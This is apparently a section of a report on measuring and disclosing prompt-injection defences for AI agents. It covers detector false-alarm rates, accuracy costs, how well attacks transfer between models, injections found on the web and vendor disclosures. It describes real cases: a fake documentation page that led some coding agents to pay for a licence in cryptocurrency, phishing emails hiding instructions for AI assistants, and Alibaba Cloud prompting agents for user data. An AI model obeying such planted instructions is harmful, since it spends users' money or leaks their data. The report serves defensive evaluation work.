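A detector that never raises a false alarm can still be useless. *PromptSleuth* (2025) tested a detector that works on the same principle as Data Sentinel. The detector raised no false alarms but missed every attack.

After Zhang and colleagues retrained the screenshot guard WARD, it wrongly flagged 38.9 percent of harmless pop-ups in computer use. It would therefore stop an agent at about 39 of every 100. Many tasks involve more than one pop-up. If the guard's mistakes were independent, it would interrupt a task with three harmless pop-ups

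1 − (1 − 0.389)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 77 percent

of the time. A customer would probably switch it off, and would then have no protection from it at all.

A defence can make a model less useful without raising an obvious false alarm, for instance by making it less accurate. Yin and colleagues measured this across 13 benchmarks, using a small open model and their own automated attacker. All figures in the table are percentages.

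| Defence | Accuracy without attacks | Attack success, 1 attempt | Attack success, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 92 | 100 |
| Repeating the user's request | 74 | 91 | 99 |
| PIGuard | 72 | 82 | 92 |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 89 | 96 |
| Data Sentinel | 55 | 52 | 63 |

Data Sentinel stopped the most attacks in these tests but also reduced accuracy the most. PromptGuard reduced accuracy more than PIGuard did and stopped fewer attacks, so on these results there would be no reason to choose it. Both comparisons require measuring accuracy as well as attack success rates.

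*Indirect Prompt Injections* recommends publishing three figures together: the attack success rate, the share of user tasks completed without an attack, and the share completed during one. It also warns that in some benchmarks the injection overwrites information the agent needs. If the test replaces the amount on a bill with an attack, for example, the agent can't pay the bill however well the defence works.

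Tests of systems that restrict an agent's actions also need to report how often the system asks the user for approval. CaMeL and similar designs can keep tasks going by asking, so they can score well in a test where the user always answers correctly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes counting these requests, measuring the extra computing the system needs, and testing it against an attacker who knows its policy.

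### How much practice the attacker should get

Anthropic calls its coding test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan's automated attacker practises on the exact tasks in the test, which a criminal usually couldn't do. Real attackers also risk being detected. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre expects that they will have to refine their attacks, and advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack in its early stages.

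Critics reply that attackers can practise elsewhere and reuse whatever works. Jain and colleagues tested this by replaying the attacks from 62 successful battles. The attacks worked 67 percent of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12 percent of the time against the other two models.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on which model it beat first. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but only 6 of 114 trials succeeded in the other direction. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern from a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They successfully attacked every model at least once, and attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

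The critics seem right about practice, since an attacker can perfect an attack on their own copy of a product. Anthropic's point about the user's exact task is also reasonable, but a test can respect it without weakening the attacker. When CAISI attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its testers developed their attacks on some tasks and measured them on others. Google does something similar. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how Google makes its automated attacks as strong as possible, because weak ones reveal little, and measures them on varied conversations that the attacker hasn't seen.

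Practising on the test scenarios themselves is still a good way to look for the worst case, but the results need a label so that readers don't mistake them for a forecast.

### Injections found in the wild

Most of the injections researchers have found outside laboratories are much cruder than the ones in these tests. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month, and found mainly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and requests for AI systems to stay away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments and were unlikely to work. The number of malicious injections grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, from a small base.

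In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. Most came from a few templates, so people evidently copy injections from one another. In tests on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8 percent of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models reading plain text.

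False alarms are a bigger problem when injections are this rare. If one page in 100,000 contained an injection, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real injection. When Google looked for injections, its simplest searches mostly found articles about prompt injection instead.

The surveys provide little evidence about injections in images. About 70 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so an agent working only from screenshots wouldn't see them. Google searched for known phrases in text, which would miss writing inside a picture.

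In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the page on agents running 26 different models, and four made the payment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A second site posed as a cryptocurrency service and fooled two models, but it fooled neither when they could compare it with the real site.

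In October another security company, Barracuda, reported phishing emails that contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for their AI assistant. Mascellino notes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) that Barracuda didn't say how common these emails were. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Not all the senders are criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer, as a measure against abuse. In December it said it would stop.

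This record supports Anthropic's view that few attackers today resemble its automated attacker. It is weaker evidence about next year, because Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable to hijack, and attackers can use AI to automate their work. A developer could reasonably publish two attack success rates, one for attacks copied from real websites and emails and one for a skilled attacker who adapts to the defence.

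### Reporting after release

Published results go out of date as attackers improve, so developers should rerun tests on models that customers still use. Anthropic reran its tests on Opus 5 and corrected an earlier error, but it published the new figures in the system card for Fable 5.1, where Opus 5 customers may not think to look. A dated correction beside the original figure would be more useful.

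Developers should also say when a fix is partial, as Perplexity's first fix for Comet was. They should state which attack they retested, whether they tried variations of it, and which other kinds of input could still carry an injection.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, which brings in people who adapt their attacks to the current product. Anthropic ran a one-week bounty for prompt injection against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat found only a biology bounty in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Google has a standing reward programme for flaws in its AI products. The number of reports depends on the prize and on who takes part, so few reports are weak evidence of safety unless the company also publishes how many people tried and for how long.

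Security researchers often wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw in ordinary software. Aim Security waited about five months to publish EchoLeak, until Microsoft had fixed it, while Brave published the first Comet flaw after 26 days and the screenshot flaw after 20. Waiting for a complete fix for prompt injection makes little sense, since there may never be one. A fixed deadline at least ensures that users find out which features to switch off.

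Testers must also decide how much to publish. Nobody can check a result without knowing what the testers did, but ready-made attack text helps criminals as well as other researchers. tairc favours publishing the system tested, the assumptions about the attacker and the range of attacks, but withholding attack text that others could reuse. Nasr and colleagues put more weight on openness, as their decision to publish showed.

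Researchers can reconcile these positions by publishing general methods for finding attacks and sharing the exact wording of the attacks privately with trusted testers. The methods are useful to every tester, but wording that hijacks a product on sale today is useful mainly to its developer and to attackers. CAISI, for example, will receive the data from the 13-model contest privately.

### What developers disclose

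VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection by the spring of 2026.

| Company and model | Settings tested | Main result | Rates for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Attack success rates, with and without safeguards | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connections to outside services | Robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks | No |
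| Google, Gemini 3 | None published | Described as more resistant, without a figure | No |
| Meta, Llama with separate safeguards | AgentDojo | Attack success cut from 17.6 to 1.75 percent | No |

Anthropic disclosed by far the most, including a headline figure of 31.5 percent for browser attacks without safeguards. That figure makes it look worse than a company that publishes nothing. VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to treat a setting with no published rate as untested.

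A large rise in successful attacks can also look small when reported as a robustness score. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963, which means the share of attacks that succeeded rose more than tenfold, from 0.2 to 3.7 percent.

VentureBeat described Anthropic's browser attacker as adapting in real time. That seems to go too far, because Anthropic later explained that it had prepared the attacks against Opus 4.7. Even the most detailed disclosure misled a careful reader about whether the attacker adapted in real time, which is one of the most important facts.

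### Official guidance

In guidance published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain whatever they buy, and to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. He recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

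Willison (2025) is more critical of partial defences. People often tell him that a measure that works 99 percent of the time is still worthwhile, and he replies that nobody would accept this for SQL injection, where the right fix works every time. This is a good reason not to call such a measure a solution, but it doesn't justify leaving the measure out, as long as the system also limits what a successful attack can do.

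In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for evidence on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the answers may inform technical guidelines.

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance in May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise developers to test agents throughout development, to sample several outputs for the same prompt, and to vary an agent's tools, permissions and independence. They say organisations that run agents should keep testing them with attacks after deployment, and give an agent less independence if it fails. The agencies also want testers to share their findings.

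They consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" because existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and capture only part of what happens in real use. They therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.
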